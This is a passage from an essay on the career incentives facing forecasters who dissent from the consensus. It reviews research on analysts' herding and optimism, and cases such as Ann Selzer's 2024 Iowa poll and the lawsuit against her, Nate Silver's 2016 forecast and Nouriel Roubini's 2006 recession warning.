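Moves between firms are easier to interpret. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, studied 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerage firms between 1983 and 2000. Each year they classed about ten firms as high-status, based on how many of each firm's analysts placed in *Institutional Investor* magazine's poll of investors. These firms paid much more, so moving to one was normally a promotion and moving from one to a lower-status firm was a demotion.

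An analyst counted as optimistic about a company if her forecast was above the average of the other analysts' forecasts. The most optimistic tenth of analysts were above that average for about two thirds or more of their companies. The table compares analysts' chances of moving in a given year, and its figures for optimism control for accuracy.

| Analyst's record over three years | Moving down from a high-status firm | Moving up to one |
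|---|---|---|
| Average chance | 7.8% | 2.7% |
| Least accurate tenth | +4.8 points | −1.4 points |
| Most accurate tenth | −2.5 points (could be chance) | +1.1 points |
| Most optimistic tenth | −3.2 points | +2.5 points |
| Least optimistic tenth | +0.4 points (could be chance) | −0.3 points (could be chance) |

Accuracy improved an analyst's chance of promotion, but optimism improved it more, nearly doubling it. The least optimistic analysts were about as likely to be promoted as those in the middle. Firms seem to have rewarded forecasts they liked and imposed little extra penalty for the gloomiest ones. The consensus was already too high on average, so an analyst who wanted that reward had to forecast even higher.

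Brokerage firms had commercial reasons to reward optimistic analysts. High forecasts encourage investors to buy shares, which earns the firm commissions, and they please companies that might hire its bankers. If this explanation is right, accuracy should matter less when an analyst covers companies that her firm recently took public. Hong and Kubik found that it did, and that optimism was rewarded more among these analysts. Taken literally, their estimates imply that the penalty for inaccuracy disappeared once such companies made up about a tenth of those an analyst covered. Both results are barely significant even by a lenient standard, so the exact fraction is unreliable.

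The penalty for inaccuracy was also more than 80% smaller during the stock market boom of 1996–2000 than in 1986–1995, on the scale of the study's statistical model. Across the whole study, analysts who had won first place in the magazine's previous annual poll didn't seem to suffer this penalty. A strong reputation may let a forecaster survive bad forecasts that would damage someone less well known.

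None of this proves that individual analysts published numbers they didn't believe. Hong and Kubik recall that the investment bank Merrill Lynch lost Jonathan Cohen, an internet analyst who relied on valuation models and couldn't go along with companies' own projections, and then hired Henry Blodget, who was happy to follow them. A firm that replaces cautious analysts with enthusiastic ones will publish higher forecasts even if they are all sincere. How far to trust a group of forecasters therefore depends on who kept their jobs, as well as on whether those who remain are honest.

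### Herding or shared information

A penalty for boldness gives analysts a reason to herd, but doesn't show that they do. One common argument that they herd is based on how closely their forecasts agree. *Experts' earning forecasts* compares the spread of analysts' forecasts with the size of their errors and infers strong herding. *How does informational heterogeneity affect the quality of forecasts?* (2009) describes the same pattern, with forecasts closer to one another than to actual earnings. It also cites a later study that classed about 75% of analysts as herding and 10% as doing the opposite.

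Honest analysts could easily produce that pattern. Suppose ten of them attend the same company briefing and all forecast earnings of about $1.00 a share. A fire then closes the main factory, and the company earns $0.80 a share. The forecasts are within a cent or two of each other and about 20 cents from actual earnings, though nobody copied anyone. Analysts share most of their information, and events that surprise one usually surprise the rest.

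Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati designed a test in 2006 that avoids this problem. It relies on the fact that an honest best guess should be too high about as often as it is too low, whatever information went into it. Suppose the consensus is $1.00 and an analyst's evidence, including what she has learned from the consensus, points to $1.10. Actual earnings usually fall within 10 cents of her best guess (a standard deviation of 10 cents). If she adjusts her number for the sake of her reputation, she changes the chance that it will be too high:

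| What she publishes | Chance that it is too high |
|---|---|
| $1.05 (herding) | 31% |
| $1.10 (honest) | 50% |
| $1.15 (exaggeration) | 69% |

A single forecast can't show whether an analyst is herding, but a researcher can collect thousands of forecasts that were above the consensus and count how many were too high. If fewer than half were, analysts were shading their forecasts toward the consensus. Analysts who share information may honestly arrive at forecasts very close to the consensus, but those above it should still be too high half the time.

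General optimism could bias this count, so the test also uses forecasts below the consensus. Suppose every analyst adds 5 cents to please companies. An analyst whose honest guess is $1.10 publishes $1.15, which is too high 69% of the time. One whose honest guess is $0.90 publishes $0.95, which is still below the consensus and is too low only 31% of the time. These average 50%, so the test correctly shows neither herding nor exaggeration. The effect of an unexpected recession that reduces every company's earnings cancels out in much the same way.

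Bernhardt and his co-authors found that analysts' forecasts tended to be further from the consensus than their evidence justified. Eric Zitzewitz had reached the same conclusion in 2001 by comparing each forecast's distance from the consensus with that of actual earnings. If forecasts 10 cents above the consensus are followed, on average, by earnings only 5 cents above it, analysts have doubled the difference their evidence supported.

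These methods show that forecasts are too far from the consensus, but not why. An analyst may deliberately misreport her forecast to get attention, or she may overshoot by accident because she overrates her own research. The methods also can't detect an information cascade, because forecasters who sincerely follow others are publishing their best guess.

### Bold forecasts and better information

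The finding that employers punish boldness is compatible with the finding that analysts exaggerate. Hong and colleagues measured the distance between a forecast and the consensus, while Bernhardt and his co-authors tested whether that distance was larger than it should have been. Suppose experienced analysts exaggerate their differences from the consensus by half and inexperienced ones by a tenth. The inexperienced analysts are less bold, perhaps because they fear for their jobs, but neither group is herding.

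Inexperienced analysts may also have less information of their own. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they had been accurate in the past, had more experience, worked for larger brokerages, or followed fewer industries. All of these could mean that an analyst has better information, which would justify moving further from the consensus.

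They classify a forecast as bold if it is above both the analyst's previous forecast and the current consensus, or below both, and as herding if it lies between the two. For example, if an analyst's previous forecast was $1.00 and the consensus is now $1.10, a new forecast of $1.20 or $0.95 is bold, while one of $1.05 is herding. Bold forecasts were more accurate on average.

Bold analysts may still have been exaggerating. If an analyst's evidence points to $1.10 when the consensus is $1.00, copying the consensus puts her 10 cents from her best guess, while publishing $1.15 puts her only 5 cents away. An exaggerated forecast is closer to her best guess than the consensus is, as long as she less than doubles her actual difference from the consensus. An investor may therefore learn more from an analyst who somewhat overstates her disagreement than from one who hides it.

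The word "herding" in this study can be misleading for the same reason. A forecast of $1.05 may be an honest average of the analyst's earlier opinion and what she has since learned from her colleagues. Clement and Tse's result is a reason to listen to analysts who move past the consensus, but it doesn't show that those who stop short of it are hiding anything.

Analysts also tend to become bolder when they are behind their peers. *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, Yin and Zhang's study of forecasts from 1991 to 2007, found that analysts who were behind partway through the year became bolder during the remainder than those who were ahead, and that the effect was larger when less time remained. An analyst who is behind has little to gain from matching the leaders. The effect was also larger among inexperienced analysts, who had the most to fear from boldness according to Hong and colleagues.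 An inexperienced analyst may therefore stay close to the consensus until she falls behind, then take more risk.

Starting a new job seems to have the opposite effect. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) reports that analysts herd strongly after they change employers, with no significant overall effect on their accuracy. It suggests that they herd because the new workplace is unfamiliar. Fear of making a bad first impression would also explain the herding, and would affect experienced analysts as well as beginners.

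Analysts can also hurt their careers by copying. A summary from the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business describes research by Altinkiliç and co-authors on analysts who issue negligent reports, including ones that merely follow earlier reports or company news. These analysts were less likely to be promoted and more likely to move down, and the top banks punished them more than other banks did. *Speed and Expertise in Stock Picking* finds that analysts who change their stock recommendations less often are less likely to herd and tend to have better careers. These studies concern reports and recommendations rather than earnings forecasts, but they suggest that employers value independence when they can see that it produces something useful.

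### Named and anonymous economists

Economists who forecast growth and inflation mostly study the same official statistics, so they have less reason than company analysts to disagree. In a 2002 paper, Owen Lamont examined forecasts that economists gave *Business Week* under their own names, and reported that the economists made more radical forecasts as they became older and more established. Hong and Kubik cite an earlier version of his work as similar to the findings on stock analysts. The radical forecasts were generally less accurate, so economists' accuracy declined as their careers advanced.

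This pattern fits the prediction that forecasters become less cautious once they have learned how good they are, or once a single mistake can no longer ruin them. Age could also have affected their judgment. An economist who has been right a few times may become overconfident, and one who has run a firm for twenty years may have less time for research. Either could publish worse and more extreme forecasts without any thought for her reputation.

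In 1997, Tom Stark, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, wrote a response to an earlier version of Lamont's paper. He looked for the same pattern in the bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, which publishes each person's forecasts under a number instead of a name. He did not find that these forecasters became more radical with experience.

This comparison is the closest available to an experiment on reputation, because the two surveys cover similar people and outcomes but only one publicly identifies the forecasters. If experience simply made economists overconfident, the anonymous forecasts should also have become more radical with experience. They did not, which suggests that the established economists in *Business Week* were exaggerating for an audience.

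The named and anonymous surveys differed in their participants, timing and question details, whereas a real experiment would have assigned economists to one or the other at random. An identification number may also stay with a firm after its economist leaves, which makes experience harder to measure. Any of these problems could have hidden a real effect of age in the anonymous survey.

Anonymity may also affect forecasts less than expected. A bank that has already published a forecast for its clients may send the same one to an anonymous survey, because preparing a second would take time and could cause embarrassment inside the firm. If many banks do this, named and anonymous surveys should look alike even if reputation strongly affects both. This makes the difference between Lamont's and Stark's results more interesting, but it also means that an anonymous forecast isn't necessarily honest.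 A better test would ask the same economists for a named forecast and an anonymous one on the same day, and reward the anonymous one only for accuracy.

### Why economists miss recessions

Recessions are unpopular with almost everyone who reads economic forecasts, including governments and most businesses. Zidong An, João Jalles and Prakash Loungani examined forecasts of annual growth for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014, a period that included 153 recessions. In April of the year before each recession, the average private forecast had predicted only five of the 153. Forecasters usually recognised that a recession year would be worse than normal, but they badly underestimated how much worse until the year was almost over.

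The number five is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it seems. A growth forecast is a single figure, and an honest one can be positive even when the forecaster is seriously worried about a recession. Suppose she believes there is a 30% chance of a recession in which the economy shrinks by 2%, and a 70% chance that it grows by 3%. Her expected growth is 1.5%. If the recession comes, researchers will say she missed it, though she gave it a 30% chance. With these growth figures, she would have to put the chance of a recession above 60% before her forecast fell below zero.

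Recessions occurred in only about a tenth of the country-years in the study, and their signs are often faint in April of the year before, so honest forecasters would have predicted few of them that early. The actual forecasters' failure to catch up during the recession year is harder to excuse.

An and his co-authors found that forecasters missed strong booms as well as recessions. They take this as a sign that forecasters are slow to absorb any news, good or bad, as William Nordhaus had argued in 1987. If economists were hiding bad news to avoid upsetting people, they should be much quicker to predict booms than recessions. Private and official forecasts were also nearly identical, although a bank and an international organisation have to please different people. These results count against the idea that economists miss recessions mainly because they want to avoid upsetting people.

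Reputation may still play a part. An economist who fears standing alone will stay near the consensus whether her evidence points to a recession or a boom. An official forecaster and a private one may each be watching what the other publishes. Slow updating may itself protect a reputation, because a series of small cuts looks like a response to new data, while a large revision suggests that the earlier forecast was wrong, as in Prendergast and Stole's model.

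Nordhaus proposed a way to detect slow updating. If a forecaster uses everything she knows, nobody should be able to predict her next revision from her last one. If one cut to her forecast tends to follow another, she probably had reason to make a larger cut the first time. The test works best on individuals, because in a group some people may learn of a problem in March and others in May, so the average forecast will fall gradually even if each person updates fully and immediately.

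Even when applied to individuals, the test can't show whether a forecaster was slow to understand the news or reluctant to admit how much it had changed her mind. It would help to compare the recession probabilities economists give under their own names with those they give anonymously. If the anonymous probabilities rose earlier, the economists' fear for their reputations would be a likely reason. If both rose late, the economists probably hadn't recognised the danger.

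### A 100% chance of recession

In October 2022, Bloomberg Economics published a model estimate that the United States had a 100% chance of entering a recession within a year, up from 65% in the previous estimate. Economists surveyed by Bloomberg gave an average probability of 60%. The economy kept growing, and the committee that dates American recessions has not identified one in that period.

The economists' 60% forecast received a Brier score of 0.36, and the 100% forecast received a 1, the worst possible score. The 100% forecast was also one of the few public forecasts that a single outcome could refute.

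The Brier score does little to deter forecasters from overstating their confidence. A forecaster who believes 95% and publishes 100% worsens her expected score by only 0.0025, and "100%" makes a far better headline. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, is much stricter because it grades a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. Giving zero probability to something that happens therefore earns an infinite penalty, which no amount of publicity could offset if her pay depended on the score.

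Bloomberg's number came from a statistical model of economic and financial indicators, so it wasn't necessarily a deliberate exaggeration. The United States has had only about eight recessions since the late 1960s, and a model can easily find a combination of indicators that preceded all of them and never gave a false alarm. When that combination appears again, the model will produce a probability near 100%, which can then be rounded to 100%. In 2022 the economy was also recovering from a pandemic, so the old relationships between indicators and recessions were less reliable than usual.

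The forecasters could have allowed for the chance that the model was wrong. If they thought there was a 20% chance that its historical patterns no longer applied, and a 30% chance of a recession in that case, their overall probability should have been 86%, even if they trusted the model completely otherwise. That forecast would still have been alarming, and it would have shown readers that the forecasters knew they could be mistaken.

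Most of the economists surveyed in 2022 thought a recession was more likely than not, which also counts against the idea that economists never predict recessions because audiences dislike them. Once that view had become the consensus, an economist who expected continued growth dissented from it, and a forecaster could look bolder than her peers by being more certain of the recession they already expected.

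## Weighing what has happened to forecasters who dissented

A forecaster who publishes an outlier can lose standing when it appears and again when people learn the outcome. Studies of analysts' job losses capture some of this, but they leave out ridicule, threats and lawsuits, which individual cases show more clearly. Those cases are easy to misread, though, because people tend to assume that a forecaster who leaves a job after an unpopular forecast left because of it.

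### How outliers made Ann Selzer's reputation

Ann Selzer ran the *Des Moines Register*'s Iowa Poll for 27 years. She weighted everyone her interviewers reached to match Iowa's population, then counted only those who had already voted or said they definitely would. Many pollsters instead decide in advance what the electorate will look like, usually from past turnout. In Iowa PBS's *J. Ann Selzer* (2024), she described her method as getting out of the way of her data.

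Her final poll before Iowa's 2008 Democratic caucuses, the local meetings that help choose a presidential candidate, showed Barack Obama winning and 60% of participants attending for the first time. Political insiders objected that the share of newcomers had never been higher than 20%. Obama won, and about 57% of participants were newcomers.

Three later outlier polls favoured Republicans and also proved right. The table compares them with Ann Selzer's final poll of 2024, using figures from Bleeding Heartland's *Top Iowa Republicans smear Ann Selzer* (2024) and other accounts.

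| Race in Iowa | Selzer's final poll | Other polls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, 2014 | Joni Ernst (Republican) +7 | None gave Ernst a comfortable lead | Ernst +8 |
| President, 2016 | Trump +7 | Mostly close | Trump +9 |
| President, 2020 | Trump +7 | The last seven ranged from Biden +3 to Trump +2 | Trump +8 |
| President, 2024 | Harris +3 | Average of Trump +3.4 | Trump +13 |

For 16 years, dissent was very good for Ann Selzer's reputation. CJR's *Iowa's Ann Selzer on what journalists need to know about polling* (2015) says her 2008 and 2014 polls secured it, and FiveThirtyEight put her firm at the top of its ratings. According to Semafor's *Iowa's top pollster shocks race with finding that Harris leads Trump*, her willingness to depart from conventional wisdom was a big reason people respected her polls.

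Selzer's record probably reflected luck as well as skill. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Harris leading outright in final Selzer poll* (2024) quotes a list of seven of her final polls from 2012 to 2022, which missed the winning margin by an average of less than two points. Polls of 800 people chosen perfectly at random would miss by about 2.7 points on average, and only about one in six pollsters using such samples would match her record over seven polls. One of the polls on the list had the wrong winner, in the 2018 race for governor. The list also starts too late to include her final 2004 poll, which had John Kerry ahead in Iowa, where George W. Bush narrowly won.

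### The poll that missed by 16 points

On 2 November 2024, three days before the presidential election, the *Register* published Selzer's poll showing Kamala Harris leading Donald Trump 47% to 44%. An Emerson College poll released the same night had Trump 9 points ahead.

Other analysts doubted the result but treated her with respect. In *A shocking Iowa poll means somebody is going to be wrong*, Silver (2024) wrote that publishing it had taken "an incredible amount of guts" but that she would probably be wrong. Harris's chance of winning Iowa in his model rose from 9% to 17%. In *What To Make of the Selzer Poll?*, Trende (2024) called her a great pollster but found the arguments against her result stronger than those for it. Both combined the outlier with the other evidence, as a reader should.

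Politicians criticized the poll more harshly. In a post, Trump attributed it to a "Trump hater" (Los Angeles Times, 2024). The next day, he told a rally in Pennsylvania that one of his enemies had published it and that such polls should be illegal (Little Village, 2024). Jeff Kaufmann, who chaired Iowa's Republican Party, called the poll propaganda.

Trump won Iowa by 13 points, so Selzer's poll missed the margin by 16. Random sampling alone would produce an error that large in fewer than one in 500,000 polls of that size, so her sample must have been unrepresentative. In Iowa Public Radio's *Ann Selzer clarifies her exit from political polling* (2024), Selzer said her interviewers had told her that some people yelled "Trump" and hung up.

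Weighting the poll by how people said they had voted in 2020 would have put Trump 6 points ahead and removed more than half of the error. But Selzer had reasonable grounds not to, because past electorates had been a poor guide in 2008. She had used much the same method since then, so she didn't adopt it to get this result.

Selzer's past accuracy may have made the error harder to catch. Fox 2 Detroit's *Veteran pollster Ann Selzer ending election polling after 'big miss'* quotes her suggesting that it had "made the outlier position too comfortable." She told Iowa PBS that the *Register*'s editors debated in 1988 whether to publish a poll showing Michael Dukakis with a huge lead, and that the poll turned out to be fine. By 2024 she and the paper had seen several results that looked wrong but were right, so they had less reason to worry about another shocking one than a pollster without that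 history would have had.

She was still right to publish. Survation had withheld a correct outlier in 2015, and neither firm could know beforehand whether its poll was right. If pollsters publish only the outliers they feel sure about, readers will see more agreement among polls than there really is.

### What the miss cost her

Selzer announced on 17 November 2024 that she was leaving election polling. MediaPost's *Trump Pulls Lawsuit Against Iowa Pollster J. Ann Selzer* was among the articles that linked this to the miss, citing the timing of her announcement as a sign that her career may have suffered. But Selzer said she had told the *Register* more than a year earlier that she wouldn't renew her contract, and the paper's executive editor, Carol Hunter, confirmed this in a column that Little Village quoted. So she had decided to leave before the poll, though she told Iowa Public Radio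 that the miss might have affected when she announced it.

She wasn't retiring either, and kept her company open for private research. A month after the election, she told Iowa PBS that several clients had been in touch about new work. People who had hired her before seem to have judged her on more than that one poll.

The attacks on her honesty were harder to ignore. Trump accused her of possible election fraud and wrote that an investigation was "fully called for". Bleeding Heartland reported that local police had warned her about threats on social media and that she had taken safety precautions. Several prominent Republicans accused her of skewing polls towards Democrats, although her best-known outliers since 2014 had favoured Republicans. Earlier that year, Silver had reviewed 54 of her polls and found that they leaned towards Democrats by an average of only 0.1 points.

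In December 2024 Trump sued Selzer, her company, the *Register* and its owner, Gannett, for consumer fraud. He wanted triple damages and an order barring them from publishing "deceptive" polls, according to FIRE's *Trump v. Selzer*. FIRE, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, is a free speech organisation that defended Selzer without charge. A newspaper subscriber brought a similar suit in January 2025.

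Trump's case took 21 months to reach a ruling, partly because of a dispute over which court should hear it. The case moved to federal court, where Trump added two Iowa Republicans as plaintiffs and asked to return to state court. According to FIRE's *Motion and Brief in Support of Motion for Stay* (2025), the judge refused, finding that the additions seemed designed to deprive the federal court of jurisdiction. The plaintiffs then filed a new suit in state court on 30 June 2025. *Why Trump's lawsuit against Selzer, Des Moines Register failed on every level* (Belin, 2026) notes that an Iowa law took effect the next day directing judges to resolve suits over public speech as early as possible.

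Selzer won both cases. A federal court dismissed the subscriber's suit on 6 November 2025, according to FIRE's *VICTORY! Federal district court dismisses class-action suit against pollster J. Ann Selzer* (2025). Judge Scott Beattie dismissed Trump's suit on 23 September 2026, ruling that the First Amendment protected the poll. Fischer's *Judge tosses Trump's lawsuit against Des Moines Register* (2026) reports that Trump's lawyers planned to appeal to the Iowa Supreme Court.

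The plaintiffs had argued that the poll's distance from the consensus was evidence of dishonesty. Their complaint called the poll "so implausible that no objective pollster could have honestly advanced it," according to The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Trump v. Selzer et al (Iowa District Court for Polk County, 2026)* (2026). If courts accepted this argument, every honest outlier would expose a pollster to a fraud claim, and pollsters would be safest adjusting their results to match other polls. Beattie rejected the argument, writing that an inaccurate estimate "is evidence only of error".

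The ruling makes similar suits less likely to succeed, but it can still take a pollster years to win one. Pardau, a lawyer for the pollsters' association AAPOR, warns in *The Assessment and Impact of Donald Trump's Lawsuit Against Ann Selzer* that the risk of litigation could deter pollsters from publishing unexpected results. Pardau advises them to have whoever commissions a poll agree beforehand to cover claims by third parties. A forecaster who expects a hostile reaction should probably get that agreement in writing before she knows her result.

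### FiveThirtyEight's 29% in 2016

Silver's 2016 forecast also made him an outlier, but he gave a probability. *Unskewing the Election* (2016), a blog post from election day, compares his forecast with others. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump almost 30%, the *New York Times* gave him 16%, and no other forecast in the comparison went above 12%. HuffPost gave him 1.8%, and the Princeton Election Consortium, run by the neuroscientist Sam Wang, gave him about 1%.

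The weekend before the vote, Ryan Grim of HuffPost accused Silver of "unskewing" the polls in Trump's direction, that is, altering the data to correct an imagined bias. Wang (2016) was milder, calling FiveThirtyEight's forecasts "a bit underconfident and volatile" in *Slow train coming*, a post published five days before the election.

In the comments under Wang's post, one anxious reader wrote that only his model was calming. Another, who reported building forecasting systems for large internet companies, said such systems would have excluded FiveThirtyEight for being too far from the other models. This rule would have removed the most useful forecast. It would also make any set of forecasts look more certain each time it ran, even if no forecaster chose to herd.

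Silver had given reasons for his number. More voters than in 2012 were undecided or supported minor parties, and an error in one state's polls was likely to recur in others. His critics could have argued that these factors mattered less than he thought without accusing him of tampering with the polls.

The confident forecasts were hard to defend even with the information available then. According to *The Models Were Telling Us Trump Could Win* (Stern, 2016), Wang calculated that the election would be a toss-up if Trump beat his polls by 2.6 points, and that Trump would probably win if he beat them by more. Wang noted that the polls had missed by 1.3, 1.2 and 2.3 points in the previous three elections.

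The three past errors have a typical size of about 1.7 points. If polling errors follow a bell curve and are equally likely to favour either party, this implies a 6% chance that Trump would gain at least 2.6 points. Allowing for the small sample of three elections raises the chance to about 11%. To get 1%, Wang needed a typical error of about 1.1 points, smaller than any of the three he had cited. A commenter on his post had made much the same objection, writing that an error of about three points was "nothing unusual".

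Trump's win favoured FiveThirtyEight's forecast over HuffPost's by a factor of 16, whereas a Clinton win would have favoured HuffPost's by a factor of only 1.4. Few readers compare forecasts this way. Stern wrote that Silver "got the election right", but others grouped him with the forecasters who had attacked him.

Neither side's careers suffered much in a way that can be traced to the forecasts, and the job changes that followed are not good evidence of a penalty or a reward for 2016. Wang had promised to eat a bug if Trump won more than 240 electoral votes, and he ate a cricket on CNN. He kept his professorship at Princeton and later ran a project on gerrymandering. HuffPost's polling editor, Natalie Jackson, published an explanation of the error and later became research director of another polling organisation. Grim became Washington bureau chief of the news site The Intercept in 2017.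 Silver stayed at FiveThirtyEight until 2023, when its owner, Disney, was cutting jobs across the company, and then wrote independently.

Silver's reputation could easily have fared worse. He had already put up with weeks of abuse, and by his own estimate there was a 71% chance that Clinton would win and his critics would feel vindicated.

### Two warnings from inside government

An official can dissent from the government's line as well as from other forecasters. In September 2002, Lawrence Lindsey, George W. Bush's chief economic adviser, told the *Wall Street Journal* that a war with Iraq might cost $100 billion to $200 billion. The White House hadn't published an estimate. Its budget director, Mitch Daniels, called Lindsey's figure very high and at the end of the year spoke of $50 billion to $60 billion. The Congressional Research Service later counted more than $800 billion in spending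 on the war. Lindsey is remembered as having been right, though his highest figure was only about a quarter of that total.

Lindsey resigned that December at the White House's request, which is well documented. His war estimate may have contributed, but many people have gone further and inferred that he lost his job because of it. The White House forced out the Treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill, on the same day, and newspapers reported that Bush wanted a new economic team.

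Nancy Messonnier, who directed the respiratory disease centre at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), told reporters on 25 February 2020 that the spread of COVID-19 in American communities was a question of when, rather than if. She said disruption to everyday life might be severe. The same day, Trump's economic adviser Larry Kudlow said the country had contained the virus. Share prices fell, and Trump was furious. Within three weeks, schools had closed across much of the country.

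The link between the forecast and the penalty is much better documented in Messonnier's case. Witnesses told a congressional committee that her warning had angered Trump, and that the White House afterwards restricted the CDC's public briefings. She soon stopped appearing at them. Because of her warning, she lost access to the public when it was most useful, and she didn't regain it when she was proved right within three weeks. But she kept her post at the CDC until May 2021, under a different president, then left for a foundation and later became dean of a school of public health. There is little sign that the warning damaged her career in the long run.

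### Three warnings about finance

Raghuram Rajan was chief economist of the International Monetary Fund when he spoke at the Federal Reserve's 2005 conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The conference celebrated Alan Greenspan's years as chairman, and most participants thought that financial innovation had made the economy safer. Rajan argued that it had also encouraged managers to take hidden risks and copy one another, creating a greater, "albeit still small", probability of a catastrophic meltdown. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called his premise misguided. Rajan later wrote that he felt like an early Christian among "half-starved lions".

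The financial crisis began two years later. Rajan had stayed at the IMF until the end of 2006, as his term allowed, and returned to his professorship in Chicago. He became governor of India's central bank in 2013. His standing rose considerably, but the crisis made him look more certain than he had been. Without the crisis, his warning about a small probability would have been just as reasonable, but few people outside economics would remember it.

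In 2006 Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, put the chance of an American recession the following year at 70%. That September he told an audience at the IMF to expect a housing crash and a deep downturn. Most forecasters expected continued growth. Another economist at the event objected that Roubini hadn't used a mathematical model, and many listeners thought of him as a habitual pessimist. The recession began in December 2007, the last month his forecast covered. By the following summer newspapers were calling him "Dr. Doom", and he had become one of the best-known economists in the world.

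This fame gave his later forecasts a large audience, whether or not they were as good. In March 2009 he said the S&P 500 share index would probably fall to 600 or below. The index had just reached its lowest close, 676, and it more than doubled over the next few years.

Meredith Whitney also became famous for a correct warning. In October 2007, as a bank analyst, she wrote that Citigroup would have to cut its dividend, and she later said she had received death threats for it. Citigroup cut the dividend in January 2008. Whitney started her own firm in 2009. In December 2010 she said on the television programme *60 Minutes* that there could be 50 to 100 sizeable defaults by American cities and counties, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and that people should worry about this within a year.

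Specialists in municipal bonds expected far fewer defaults and immediately attacked Whitney's forecast, while nervous investors pulled money out of municipal bond funds. Defaults never reached the scale she predicted. Even Detroit's bankruptcy in 2013, the largest by an American city, involved only about $18 billion. The failed forecast badly damaged her reputation. She later managed a hedge fund, which closed in 2015 after losing money and falling out with its main investor. The losses are a documented reason for the closure. The forecast may also have made it harder to find other investors, but that is an inference.

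### Why people remember dissenters who were right

Roubini and Whitney each followed a famous success with a bad miss. Two cases can't show whether this is typical, but Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang studied the question in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010). They used the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists from July 2002 to July 2005 and treated an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average forecast. Economists who were better at calling extreme outcomes had worse records overall. The economist with the most correct extreme forecasts "had, by far, the worst forecasting record." Denrell and Fang found a similar pattern in two laboratory experiments.

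The reason is that someone who overreacts to weak evidence makes many extreme forecasts, and a few of them come true. Suppose that economic growth averages 2%, with a standard deviation of one point. Two economists do equally good research, each with a typical error of one point. The careful one gives her research half the weight and the long-run average the other half, as she should. The impulsive one publishes whatever his research suggests. Over 1,000 years of forecasts, they would do roughly as follows:

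| | Careful economist | Impulsive economist |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error | 0.7 points | 1.0 point |
| Forecasts of growth above 4% | 2 | 79 |
| Correct calls, out of 23 such booms | 1 | 14 |

If these two kinds of economist are equally common, and a reader knows only that one of them correctly called a boom, that economist is about ten times as likely to be the impulsive kind as the other kind. The reader would also need to know about his 65 false alarms to judge his next forecast.

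Good judgment can also lead forecasters to dissent. An economist with much better research should publish more extreme forecasts, and Clement and Tse found that bold earnings forecasts were more accurate on average. Denrell and Fang's result applies to people selected for a correct extreme forecast, ignoring their other forecasts. It also concerns forecasts that give a single figure rather than a probability. Silver didn't predict a Trump victory when he gave it a 29% chance, so the result is no reason to distrust him.

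The sample of known dissenters is skewed mostly because people remember those whose warnings came true and forget most of the others. Suppose that 100 forecasters each give an honest 10% probability to a different disaster, and ten of the disasters happen. If people remember eight of the ten forecasters whose warnings came true but only nine of the other 90, almost half of the remembered warnings will have come true. Someone who studies only famous dissenters will conclude that unpopular 10% forecasts are far too low and that publishing one is a good way to become famous.

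A forecaster deciding whether to publish may make the same mistake about her own prospects. Suppose publishing an unpopular 30% forecast would lose her two clients immediately, then gain her ten if the event happens or lose her another three if it doesn't. On average, she would lose about one client. She would expect to gain clients only if she put the probability above about 38%. If she thinks mainly about people like Rajan and Roubini, she will notice the ten new clients and overlook the 70% chance of losing five.

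Extreme penalties also attract attention. Trump's lawsuit against Selzer made her miss far more widely known, while pollsters who publish an unpopular result and hear no complaints don't become case studies. Famous cases can therefore make dissent look more rewarding or more dangerous than it usually is. They also leave out quiet penalties, such as an employer not renewing a contract and never saying why.

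### Comparing the cases

The last column separates documented reasons for a career change from inferred ones.

| Forecaster and forecast | Others at the time | Reaction before the outcome | Outcome | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, 2002: Iraq war to cost $100–200 billion | White House budget director: $50–60 billion | Colleagues distanced themselves | Over $800 billion | Forced out within three months. The estimate's role is inferred. |
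| Rajan, 2005: small but growing chance of a financial meltdown | Finance had become safer | Criticism from eminent economists | Crisis from 2007 | Standing rose. No job loss. |
| Roubini, 2006: 70% chance of recession in 2007 | Continued growth | Scepticism | Recession from December 2007 | Became famous, then made some poor forecasts. |
| Whitney, 2010: hundreds of billions in municipal defaults | Few defaults | Attacks from specialists; investors sold | Nothing on that scale | Reputation fell. Her fund closed after documented losses; a link to the forecast is inferred. |
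| Silver, 2016: 29% for Trump | About 1% to 16% | Accusations of distorting the polls | Trump won | Both praise and blame. No career change traceable to it. |
| Messonnier, 2020: COVID-19 will spread in the US | White House: contained | Presidential anger | It spread within weeks | Documented loss of public access. Kept her post for over a year. |
| Selzer, 2024: Harris +3 in Iowa | Trump +3.4 | Respectful doubt from analysts; attacks from Trump | Trump +13 | Threats and lawsuits. Documented plan to leave predates the poll. |

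All seven were criticized before anyone knew the outcome, and five were closer to the truth than the people they disagreed with. But these figures don't show how often dissenters are criticized or turn out to be right, because people remember these cases for those reasons. The table can't give an average penalty either. Hong, Kubik and Solomon's study of analysts is a better guide to that because it included people nobody had heard of, though employers may treat analysts differently from pollsters or officials.

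The cases show that being right doesn't reliably protect a forecaster. Rajan and Roubini gained from being right, but they were professors, and nobody they had contradicted could easily fire them. Lindsey and Messonnier each worked for an administration that disliked what they said and could remove them or keep them off the air long before the public had judged their forecasts. Four people are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a forecaster's risk depends heavily on who controls their job.

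To estimate the average outcome for dissenters, a researcher would have to list outlying forecasts before anyone knew which would come true, then follow the forecasters for several years alongside similar people who had stayed near the consensus. Polling would be a good place to start, because archives already record who published what and when. A forecaster can learn more about her own risk from her contract than from what happened to famous forecasters. She should find out who could end it, whether they want a particular answer, and who would pay her lawyers.

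## Publishing and scoring forecasts so that honesty costs less

Forecasters and the people who hire them can change some of the rules that penalize honest forecasts. Some changes protect a forecaster before she knows her own result, while others affect how she publishes it or how people grade it. All have drawbacks, and the evidence that they work is often weak.

### Registering polls in advance

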